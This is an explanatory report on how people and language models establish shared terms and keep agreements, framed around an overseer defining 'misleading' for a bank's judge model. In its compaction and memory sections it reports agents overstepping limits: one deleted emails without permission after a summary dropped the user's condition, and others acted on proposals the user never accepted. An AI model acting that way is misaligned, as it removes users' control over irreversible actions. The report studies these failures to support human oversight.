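The human pairs finished above 90% and the model pairs at 77%. People who took directions from a model did worst over time. At a loss of 15.3 points per round, they would fall from 85% to about 40% by the last round.

The human pairs also needed fewer words and turns as they went on. One pair considered several descriptions of a basket before settling on "scary rodent" in the third round. The pairs of models started with about three times as many words as the human pairs and never reduced the number. Where a person would type "got it", a model acting as matcher usually repeated the whole description, and it often asked for unnecessary confirmation. When a model directed a person, it kept adding new words to its descriptions in later rounds, even though they didn't help its partner. Some people asked clarifying questions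 at first and then gave up.

However, accuracy in this experiment depended on more than the partners' choice of terms. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or switched to the wrong basket. Even a perfect description causes an error if it comes at the wrong point in the sequence, and that error has nothing to do with pacts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this contributed to the decline, but they do not say how much.

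Their follow-up experiments suggest that it may have mattered a good deal. They ran pairs of GPT-5.2 models again with three levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues found no evidence of common ground here, because accuracy did not rise steadily. That standard is hard to meet when a pair places 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets correctly at the start. With reasoning on, the steady decline disappeared, but each setting had at most two runs, and one misplaced basket lowers a run's accuracy by 8.3 points. The models remained long-winded at every level. The follow-ups included no people, so they don't show whether a person would have found a director that reasons easier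 to follow.

The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, again in one or two runs each. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the last round whichever model directed. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy started at 25% or 33% and ended at 8% or 63%, depending on the roles. Two copies of one model may therefore do well partly because they describe things in similar ways from the start.

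### Comparing partners who never met

Reused wording is hard to interpret. If two copies of a model call a basket "a tall open cylinder with loop handles", they may have agreed on the phrase, or each may describe such baskets that way anyway. People also reuse wording for more than one reason. *When conceptual pacts are broken* distinguishes a pact with a partner from precedent, in which a speaker repeats an expression because it is already associated with the object.

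Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, built a control to separate shared history from shared habits. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair that had the same target and came at about the same point in the game. Where possible, the two rounds also had the same number of turns and the same outcome. They then treated one speaker from each pair as if the two were partners. Both speakers had described the target, but never to each other, so any wording they share must come from the item, the task or their common vocabulary. If real partners share more wording than these artificial pairs do, the excess is evidence that their history matters.

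The study compared 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken games with 45 pairs of GPT-5 models, this time with high reasoning. Each board showed 20 coloured tangram pieces, and the partners swapped roles after every correct guess. People succeeded in 99.8% of rounds and the models in 95%. People averaged 3.9 turns per correct guess in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, whereas the models took about two throughout. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the models used about 90% as many.

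The main test measured the odds that a turn contained wording both partners used, counting near-equivalents such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same. For people, the odds were 6.85 times as high with a real partner as with an unrelated one. About one in five turns in real human conversations contained shared wording, which implies roughly one in 28 for unrelated partners. For the models, the odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.61. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data do not clearly show that models shared more wording with real partners than with unrelated ones.

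On average, 97.9% of the models' turns contained wording shared with the real partner, and 98.2% contained wording shared with unrelated partners. Without the comparison with unrelated partners, the models would have looked like the better partners. An overseer who thinks a model has adopted her phrase "hidden cost" could run the same check by giving the same replies to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy also writes "hidden cost", the phrase is no evidence that the model learned anything from her.

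The result is weaker as evidence that models cannot form pacts. Both figures were close to 100%, which left hardly any room for a real partner to make a difference. The models wrote about 59 tokens per turn (a token is a word or part of one) and people spoke about 7, so a model's turn was almost certain to contain something its partner had also written. When Wang and colleagues measured how much wording was shared, not just whether any was, the real pairs of models shared slightly more than the unrelated ones in the middle of the game.

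Unrelated models also described exactly the same piece, while unrelated people only had to describe the same outline, possibly in another colour, which may have made people's wording less alike. The models had fewer chances to form pacts, too. A session ended as soon as one of them revealed a piece's secret two-letter tag, so the average pair of models referred to a given piece 1.7 times, compared with 3.9 for people. However, people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention.

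### Giving models a reason to be brief

Speaking takes effort, so a person who has to describe the same figure six times has good reason to shorten the description. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that partners try to minimise the work they do together, so a director may risk a short description and let the matcher ask for more. Nothing in Wang's game discouraged a model from writing long messages. Wang and colleagues accept that this may explain the length of the descriptions. They deny that it explains why reuse did not depend on the partner, since even long-winded partners could share more with each other than with strangers. But the long messages also pushed their measure close to its maximum, so the objection is stronger than they allow.

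Developers can train models to shorten their descriptions. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used TV scripts, in which characters often introduce something with a long phrase and later refer to it with a shorter one. (Several of these studies use "convention" for what this report calls a pact.) The researchers trained two small open models to prefer the short phrase for later mentions and the long phrase for first mentions, since a listener cannot understand shorthand before hearing what it stands for. The models also learned to produce a special marker before mentioning something again.

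The models were tested in a reference game without pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Over six rounds, Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama by 14%. Both also became more accurate. Without the training, models often wrote longer messages as the game went on, and asking them to be brief did not work well. People still wrote shorter messages than the trained models, at 17 characters by the last round. This comparison leaves out about a third of the human speakers, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought they had to.

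Hua and colleagues trained the models to imitate people who save effort, but did not penalize them for using more words. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a penalty. Two models played as speaker and listener, and the speaker wrote four descriptions of each target. Training then made the speaker more likely to write descriptions like the shortest one the listener understood, and less likely to write ones that were longer or that failed.

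The trained speaker then played with people, who saw four images and clicked on the one they thought it meant. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game while its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people also responded 52% faster to its messages about photographs. The model needed to be rewarded for both success and brevity. A model rewarded only for success was more accurate overall, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7%. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, accuracy fell nearly to chance in games with a simulated listener.

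These experiments show that the models are long-winded in large part because they lack an incentive to be brief. They don't show how far the shorter terms are specific to a particular partnership, because a model could learn to shorten every description in the same standard way. Message length, success and the number of new words would be much the same either way. Wang's control would be more informative here than in the original experiment, because with shorter messages the results for real and unrelated partners could differ.

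Rewarding brevity also carries a risk. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to get its point across in few words might recommend a product while withholding important information about it. In the bank example, the savings answer is short, and the customer understands every word of it. If success means only that he got an answer to his question, this reward would favour it over a longer reply that mentions the lost interest.

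### Pairs of people and models

Brief descriptions may not be enough if the two partners see the items differently. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had people and GPT-5 play a simpler game with ten tangrams. The director described one highlighted figure, and the matcher chose a figure without asking questions. Both then learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks.

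| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two models | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| Person and model | 54% to 70% | About 30 in the last block |

Here the pairs of models improved greatly, whereas those in the main experiment by Zeng and colleagues got worse. The two studies differ in many ways, including the model, the level of reasoning and the items. One likely reason for the different results is that Jones and colleagues highlighted the target, so a director could not lose its place in a sequence. Swapping roles may also have helped. The low starting point suggests that the two copies did not simply understand each other from the beginning. They seem to have learned which description went with which figure. If so, they had something like a pact even though their descriptions were extremely wordy,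 and a pair can have a pact without shortening its descriptions.

The mixed pairs scored lower on both accuracy and reuse. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs but only 5% in pairs of models, where most of the other descriptions listed geometric shapes or combined shapes with an analogy. Models directing a person were no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

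In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. Its messages to people became as short as those people sent each other, and it now reused successful descriptions more than unsuccessful ones. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. Pairs of models given the same instructions were brief and highly accurate, although the researchers had adjusted the instructions by watching such pairs play. Of the people who played with this version of the model, 59% took it for a human.

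Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. If they are right, the ability to form pacts depends on the particular pair, and we can infer little from a test of two models about how either would do with a person. But the model may also have had trouble seeing how the figures resembled what was described. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, gave six systems that match images to text a human director's first description of a tangram. They chose the right tangram out of twelve only 15% to 39% of the time, compared with about 77% to 80% for people. These systems are much simpler than GPT-5, so the comparison is only suggestive. An overseer who works with written replies can avoid this difficulty by playing the game with text, as Hua and colleagues did.

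The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their developers have since released far more capable ones. Between closely related models, scores fell from 92% to 77% in one game and rose from 56% to 99% in another, so the older scores don't reliably predict how a current model would do in a new setting. The overseer would learn more by rerunning the test with the model she intends to use.

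### From baskets to "misleading"

She could run a version with the bank's replies that combines the designs above:

1. Choose 20 replies about similar accounts, some of which mislead in different ways. Set ten of them aside.
2. She and the model separately describe what, if anything, is wrong with each of the ten, and say which they would flag.
3. They play several rounds with the other ten and swap roles. The director may not quote a reply or name the account.
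4. Both describe and judge the first ten again.
5. A fresh copy of the model, which has not played, does the same.

If the model that played moves closer to her verdicts from before the game and the fresh copy doesn't, the terms they settled on have probably changed how the model sorts replies. Her earlier verdicts are the right comparison because the game may also move her verdicts towards the model's. Ji's results suggest that any effect on undiscussed replies will be small, so she would need to repeat the game with different sets before trusting a difference.

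The game with baskets tests only part of this. It can show whether a model picks up a partner's term, keeps it between rounds and drops words its partner no longer needs. A model that fails here may also start using "hidden cost" for something else halfway through a long review. Success is much weaker evidence than failure, because a description only has to separate the target from the other items on the table. A matcher could find the "scary rodent" by its ears alone, without finding it scary. Similarly, a model could pick out the savings answer as "the one that hides a cost" because it is the only reply that never mentions interest. The model would then misjudge a reply that mentions the interest rate but leaves out the penalty. Including several replies that fit the wrong reading would make such accidental success less likely.

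A reference game with baskets also has a correct answer. The director knows which basket she means, and when the matcher chooses another, both can agree that something went wrong. But when the model passes a reply that the overseer finds misleading, she may have failed to convey her concept, or she may have to reconsider it. A reference game can't distinguish between these two cases, because it only tests whether the matcher found what the director had in mind, and her choice is assumed to be right.

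Finally, a pact holds only between the partners who made it. The bank needs a term that a new colleague, a customer and a separate judge model would apply in the same way, and none of them took part in the conversation that defined "hidden cost". The results for mixed pairs suggest a particular risk in letting the bank's assistant and judge model work out terms between themselves. Two copies of GPT-5 came to pick the right figure almost every time, while a person paired with the same model still ended up with the wrong figure about three times in ten.

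## Talking a concept through with a model and keeping the agreement

Partners in a reference game settle on terms while working on something else. An overseer can also discuss directly with the model what "misleading" means before it starts work. They may only appear to agree, or they may really agree but the model no longer follows the agreement a week later.

### A grounding conversation

The theory of grounding suggests a procedure with four steps:

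1. The overseer states the instruction and explains what it is for.
2. The model restates the instruction without using "mislead" or a synonym. It then gives a verdict and a reason for each of several borderline replies, before it has seen her verdicts.
3. The overseer corrects any verdict or reason that differs from her own. She then tries new replies, some that the correction should affect and some that it should not.
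4. They write down the agreed rule, the cases they decided and the kinds of reply it applies to, and she confirms the text.

They repeat the second and third steps until the model's verdicts are close enough to hers for the purpose.

Suppose the overseer tells a new model to flag any reply that would mislead its reader. The model answers that it will flag replies that "leave the customer with a wrong impression, even if every sentence is true", and she is happy with that definition. She then shows it a reply to a customer who asked what it would cost to send £1,000 to his daughter in France. The assistant told him that the bank charges no fee, which is true, but the bank's poor exchange rate costs him about £30. The model passes the reply because "the customer believes there is no fee, and there is none". The overseer objects that he asked about the cost and now thinks it is zero. The model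 compared his impression with what the reply stated, while she compares it with what he wanted to know.

She should give the model this reason along with the correct verdict, or it may infer that she cares only about exchange rates. She can then use two more replies to test what it has learned. In the first, a customer asks how long a transfer to France takes, and the reply says two days. The model should pass this reply even though it doesn't mention the exchange rate. In the second, a customer asks what a loan will cost, and the reply gives the interest rate but leaves out a £200 arrangement fee. The model should flag this one.

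No published experiment appears to have tested this whole procedure, but researchers have studied most of its parts.

### How often models check their understanding

The procedure leaves the probing to the overseer because models have rarely done it themselves. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which a human expert taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations, cut each one off before one of the expert's turns, and had GPT-3.5 write the next message. GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than the experts to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. When a student described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", the teacher asked if that meant a head girl, whereas GPT-3.5 replied that this was a big responsibility.

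Shaikh and colleagues concluded that models presume common ground, and that training on people's preferences makes this worse. Their evidence for the second point is mixed. In the emotional support conversations, a Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its messages before this training and 16% after it, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. A prompt that encouraged GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up questions too far, to 42% of messages, compared with 28% for people.

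Two years later, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They sorted what people and models do into three groups:

- Advancing: giving the expected next turn, acknowledging, or asking a follow-up question.
- Disambiguating: asking for clarification, or "overresponding" with more than the user asked for.
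- Addressing a failure: correcting the partner, rewording the request, or starting a new session with the same request.

Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. But users and assistants have different jobs, and in a third set of conversations, people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The tasks differed, but this suggests that a low rate of clarification is not unique to models. Models and human assistants differed more clearly in overresponding, which the models did in 45% of their turns and the human assistants in 5%. Users corrected the models in 18% of their turns and the human assistants in 3%.

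Problems also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of conversations opened with a turn that addressed a failure, and after such a turn, the next had a 30% chance of addressing one too. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or some requests may be harder than others.

The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from about 1,700 opening requests. They trained a model to forecast how the user would continue, and used its forecasts to decide whether a good assistant should clarify, follow up or simply answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when a plain answer was enough and 2% otherwise. When the researchers used the forecasting model to instruct a small Llama model on what kind of question to ask, accuracy rose to 54%. That gain comes partly from the benchmark's design, since forecasts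 of the same kind also determined the right answers. Some of those answers are also debatable. For example, the right response to "What causes tailbone pain?" in RIFTS is a clarifying question, although many people would probably prefer a list of common causes.

More recent results depend heavily on the model and the setting. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models typically answered ambiguous questions directly more than 95% of the time, even though they could recognise the ambiguity. Claude models asked most often, but for no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models that carry out long tasks can ask much more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of necessary information from simulated office tasks and let models ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash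 never asked. In an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the company's coding agent stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

Models that ask more questions may still ask them badly. *DigitalCoach* (2026) scored GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models on ten things a computer coach does, such as explaining, planning and confirming. Clarifying was the lowest or second-lowest score for each of the four models.

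### Detecting a partner's mistakes

Poelitz and colleagues designed a joint puzzle to test common ground, and it shows what can happen when neither side checks enough. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to build it. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and cannot see the target. Each pair solves four puzzles that use the same target pieces in different arrangements, so terms agreed in the first puzzle should save effort in later ones. Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the sessions, the Helper could see what the Worker had placed.

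Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next with or without this view. In earlier experiments, human pairs made up for the missing view by talking more. Here, pairs without the view didn't do this, and they made fewer clarifications and corrections than pairs with it. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model said it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another participant told the model to rotate a striped piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

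People also contributed to the problem. Abbaschian cites evidence that people are less likely to start a repair when they know their partner is artificial. Some of the Helpers also adopted the software's numbers for the pieces and typed instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". An overseer may similarly gradually adopt the model's vocabulary, which makes the conversation smoother but does not bring the model closer to her concept.

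An overseer who reads only a model's reports is in the position of a Helper without the view. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what would help someone in that position. They showed recorded exchanges from the puzzle to 210 people in the UK, who decided whether to accept each placement or step in. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

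| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

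The original messages often just repeated the Helper's words, and people who saw only these messages could not tell right from wrong. A precise description helped considerably without reducing the number of correct placements. Similarly, the overseer can ask the model to quote the relevant words of each reply and say what the customer would believe, instead of reporting that the reply "is not misleading".

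Expressions of doubt worked best when they appeared only on wrong placements, but the researchers had to know the answers to put them there. When the model's own uncertainty determined where they appeared, people became suspicious of correct placements too. Acceptance of correct placements that carried a warning fell from 87% to 49%. On the turns in this study, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so a better signal might have done less harm. Participants judged recordings, so unlike an overseer, they could not ask the model questions.

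The researchers measured uncertainty by asking models how likely each available piece was to be the one the Helper meant. Vaguer instructions made the models less certain, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty hardly changed. The models often shifted their belief to a wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones.

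A model that takes "misleading" to mean "false" is likely to be as confident as one that understands the word correctly, so the second step of the procedure has the model judge borderline cases instead of asking it whether anything is unclear.

### When a question is worth asking

Even so, a model can detect some gaps in an instruction, and it then has to decide whether to interrupt the overseer. A question is useful only if different answers would lead to different verdicts. For example, it helps to ask "Does an omitted fee count if the customer didn't ask about the cost?" but not "Should I be careful about misleading statements?" A question about the rule is usually more useful than a question about one reply. In the earlier example, one answer about omissions would have affected all 400 replies that misled by omission.

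*Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that clarifying questions can make users feel understood whether or not the information they then receive is correct. An overseer who has answered five thoughtful questions from a model may therefore feel less need to check its verdicts, even if the questions did not improve them.

Timing matters too. Gulati and colleagues describe it with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of receiving the missing information after a share t of the work, and C(t) the share of that value that the model has already lost through actions it cannot undo. Then:

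V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

Suppose the model has sorted 600 of 1,000 replies and the bank has already sent the ones the model passed. If all the replies matter equally, learning now that omissions count is at most 40% as useful as learning it at the start. If the bank has sent nothing, the model can sort the first 600 again, and the delay only adds extra work.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was missing from tasks that required software tools, the success rate was 40% without clarification, 78% when clarification came after a tenth of the work, and 44% when it came halfway through.

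Clarifications about rules and limits, the category closest to "do not mislead", stayed useful for longer. In software repair, the success rate was 81% when a missing rule or limit was supplied after a tenth of the work, 68% when it was supplied after nine tenths, and 56% when it was never supplied. This contradicts the paper's general claim that clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none, so an overseer who discovers a misunderstanding late should still correct it. The models often asked their own questions late. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 first asked after 43% of the work on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%.

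### How agreements get lost

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. This is called compaction. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent which emails to delete and added "Don't act until I tell you to". The summary kept the task but left out the condition. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. In one set of tests with conditions from real coding work, at most 28.6% of the conditions survived compaction.

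Summaries seem to preserve goals better than limits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary is therefore more likely to keep "Check these replies" than "and count omissions as misleading". Compaction need not cause harm if the summary keeps the limits. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included those limits, but did so 87% of the time when it omitted them. The overseer can protect the agreement by keeping the record outside the conversation and having the software insert it in full after every summary.

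A second kind of loss occurs between sessions, when a model stores notes about earlier conversations and retrieves some of them later. Suppose the model proposes, "From now on I'll ignore fees under £10", and the overseer replies by asking for the next batch. She has not agreed to anything, but the model's notes may record that she prefers to ignore small fees.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 invented scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant offers to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either says, "Perfect, make that the default going forward," or ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites her for drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept the invitation if she agreed to the offer and ask her if she ignored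 it. In other versions of the scenario, she accepts the offer only for certain people, changes the arrangement later, or never receives the offer. The researchers spread these exchanges over 18 sessions and combined four small, inexpensive models with four memory systems.

No combination got both the accepted and the ignored version right in more than 23% of pairs. Giving the models the complete conversations instead of notes didn't solve the problem, as they still managed only 3% to 14%. The memory systems failed at different points:

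- LangMem often lost the distinction when it wrote its notes. After a user ignored a suggestion about audiobooks, it recorded the suggestion as her preference, and all four models later acted on it.
- A-Mem stored the distinction in 94% of pairs but never retrieved it. An acceptance such as "Perfect" contains no words about invitations, so a search for notes on invitations misses it.
- MemOS more often retrieved the evidence, but the models frequently acted against it.

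A DeepSeek model with step-by-step reasoning got 7% of pairs right when given only the assistant's proposals. Labelling each proposal to show whether the user had accepted it raised this to 73%. Chen and colleagues therefore built a "grounding ledger", which records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation show this. Before any action with consequences, the software checks the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation. With complete conversations, this raised the share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen.

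About half the pairs were still wrong, even though the test used unusually clear cases. In real ChatGPT conversations, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not respond to 24%. The overseer can avoid much of this uncertainty by treating only the text she confirmed in the fourth step as agreed. She should also expand the record described earlier to include who proposed each entry and the exact words she used to accept it.

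### When to repeat the conversation

An overseer should talk the concept through again with each new model version, even if the record carries over. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. If she has come to rely on one model's questions as a warning, a lack of questions from its successor may mean something different. She should also test the new version on replies outside the record, because a model can copy the recorded verdicts without being able to extend them to new replies.

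A new overseer inherits the record but took no part in the agreement. She can judge the decided cases herself before she looks at the old verdicts. Where her verdicts differ, she may have misunderstood the rule, or she may have a different concept. If her concept is different, the bank has to decide which one to use. She should also check that her predecessor accepted each entry, because some may be proposals from the model that were never answered. Research on how agreements with models survive a change of overseer is hard to find.

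New kinds of case are easier to overlook, because neither the model nor the overseer has changed. In one of Chen's scenarios, a user accepted video calls "for calls with Leah only". Even with the full conversation available, three of the four models also set up a video call with her editor, Priya, without asking. Likewise, if the bank's assistant starts to answer questions about mortgages, the model may apply a rule about fees that the overseer had agreed only for savings accounts. A £200 fee might change a saver's decision but hardly matter to someone comparing mortgages that differ by thousands of pounds. Rather than start again, the overseer can give the model a few mortgage replies to judge, correct its verdicts, and add to the record which products the rule now covers and when the model should ask before applying it to others.

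## Testing whether the model applies the concept it can define

In the conversation about the transfer fee, the model defined "misleading" to the overseer's satisfaction, then approved a reply she found misleading. People sometimes do this too, but examiners generally treat a good definition as evidence that a student can use the word. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good definition is equally good evidence that a language model can use the word.

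### Defining and using

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to decide whether examples were real instances of the concept, write new instances under extra constraints, and edit examples to make them instances or non-instances. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and it recognised that they didn't when asked.

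For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models got 40% of the new instances and 40% of the edits wrong. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as 55% because they doubled the error rate so that 100% would correspond to guessing. The researchers call the pattern potemkin understanding, after the legendary villages that consisted only of facades.

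They also explain why a definition is normally enough for a person. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question will expose the mistake. Exams work, on this account, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Let an interpretation f be a function that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, let f\* be the correct one, and let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which:

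if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all of S correctly must have the right concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers. A model may have interpretations outside F_h, so it can pass S and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper concludes that human tests are valid for models if models and people have the same set of interpretations. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test still works if every inhuman misunderstanding a model might have leads to a wrong answer somewhere in S.

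A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the argument is too generous to people. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use what they wrote. Psychologists have found something similar with intelligence tests. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), coaching raises people's scores but makes the test a worse predictor of how they do on other tasks. The post also complains that no people took the potemkin tests, so nobody knows their failure rate. (It halves all three of the paper's failure rates to undo the doubling, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classification.)

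Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. To show that it could use "Pareto optimality", a model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Two models failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude failed none of those on psychological biases. In the classification tasks, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the examples of biases. The latter were Reddit posts labelled by majority vote among three psychologists, and some were probably borderline cases.

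A further test needed no human labels. Each model generated an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified it. The two outputs conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o but only about 1.5% of the time for o3-mini, a reasoning model. This check is useful, but a model can pass it while consistently misapplying a concept, for example by always treating "misleading" as if it meant "false".

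### Newer models

All these models are long out of date, and later studies of related abilities have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, likens potemkin understanding to the gap between knowing what to do and doing it, and calls models' understanding in practice "real but uneven".

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether a given answer is acceptable under a rule with how well they list all the answers acceptable under the same rule. On one type of task, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 as judges. When listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both still had a large gap between judging and listing on programming tasks. Reasoning closed the gap where a model could work through the rule mechanically. An overseer who asks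 a model to list the ways a reply can mislead may therefore get a list that doesn't mention omission, even from a model that would have flagged the savings answer.

Models can also accept wrong definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified definitions of technical terms, sometimes by deleting a phrase. One definition described a standby element that takes over after a failure "in a primary element". With that phrase deleted, the definition no longer specified what had to fail. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened version, although it had restored the missing phrase in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with another definition. In 78 cases, both models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected.

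Here the model had the concept but failed to notice that the text didn't express it. If the overseer leaves the clause about omissions out of her rule and asks whether the rule is complete, the model may fill the gap with its own idea of "misleading" and say yes.

### Reversing the criterion

A judge model may be able to explain a criterion that has little effect on its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, in which doctors wrote criteria for a chatbot's medical answers. The judge decided whether an answer met a criterion and then whether the same answer met a reversed version of it. If the reversal is exact, exactly one verdict should be yes. The judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs when a Gemma model had written the answers, and in 32.2% when a Llama model had.

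The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers inspected these by hand but did not report how many were faulty. That omission matters because when the judge failed, it usually found the criterion violated both times. It did so in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs, and found the criterion satisfied both times in no more than 3.1% of either.

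Imperfect reversals would produce the same pattern. Suppose the original criterion is "tells the customer about the lost interest" and the reversed one is "tells the customer that no interest is lost". The savings answer does neither, so even a perfect judge would find both criteria violated. The exact reversal would be "does not tell the customer about the lost interest". The experiment can't show how many failures came from the judge's mistakes.

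In a second experiment, the criterion stayed the same and Mistral wrote two answers, one meant to meet it and one meant to break it. Of 493 usable pairs, the judge got both answers right in 37.7% and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. Overall, it passed about 59% of the answers meant to pass and 40% of those meant to fail. The content of the answers had a small effect on its verdicts, but Mistral may have written some of the answers badly.

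Bagaria and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the criteria alone, without the answers, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. Some of that accuracy reflects real differences in how hard the criteria are to meet. But the result is still a reason to include in any test both replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

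Even a judge that follows the text closely can disagree with human labels if the labelers followed conventions that aren't in the text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which found that judges agree with each other more than with people, also looked for such conventions. The judges in the table below are Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

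| Criterion as the judges saw it | What the raters may have added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar in essays by English learners, where level 3 means "some errors" | "Some" by the standards of learners in grades 8 to 12 | The judges matched the human label on 0.4% to 19% of essays; one rater matched the other on 50% |
| A chatbot "discusses topics in depth" | In depth for a chatbot | The judges matched the label on 4% of conversations; a typical rater matched the others on 58% |
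| An answer is "entirely accurate" | Small mistakes don't count | The raters gave this level to 50 of 120 answers, Jev to 12 of 118 |
| A reply uses the supplied fact well | A reply passes if there was no fact to use | The raters passed all 18 such replies; Jev failed 16 |

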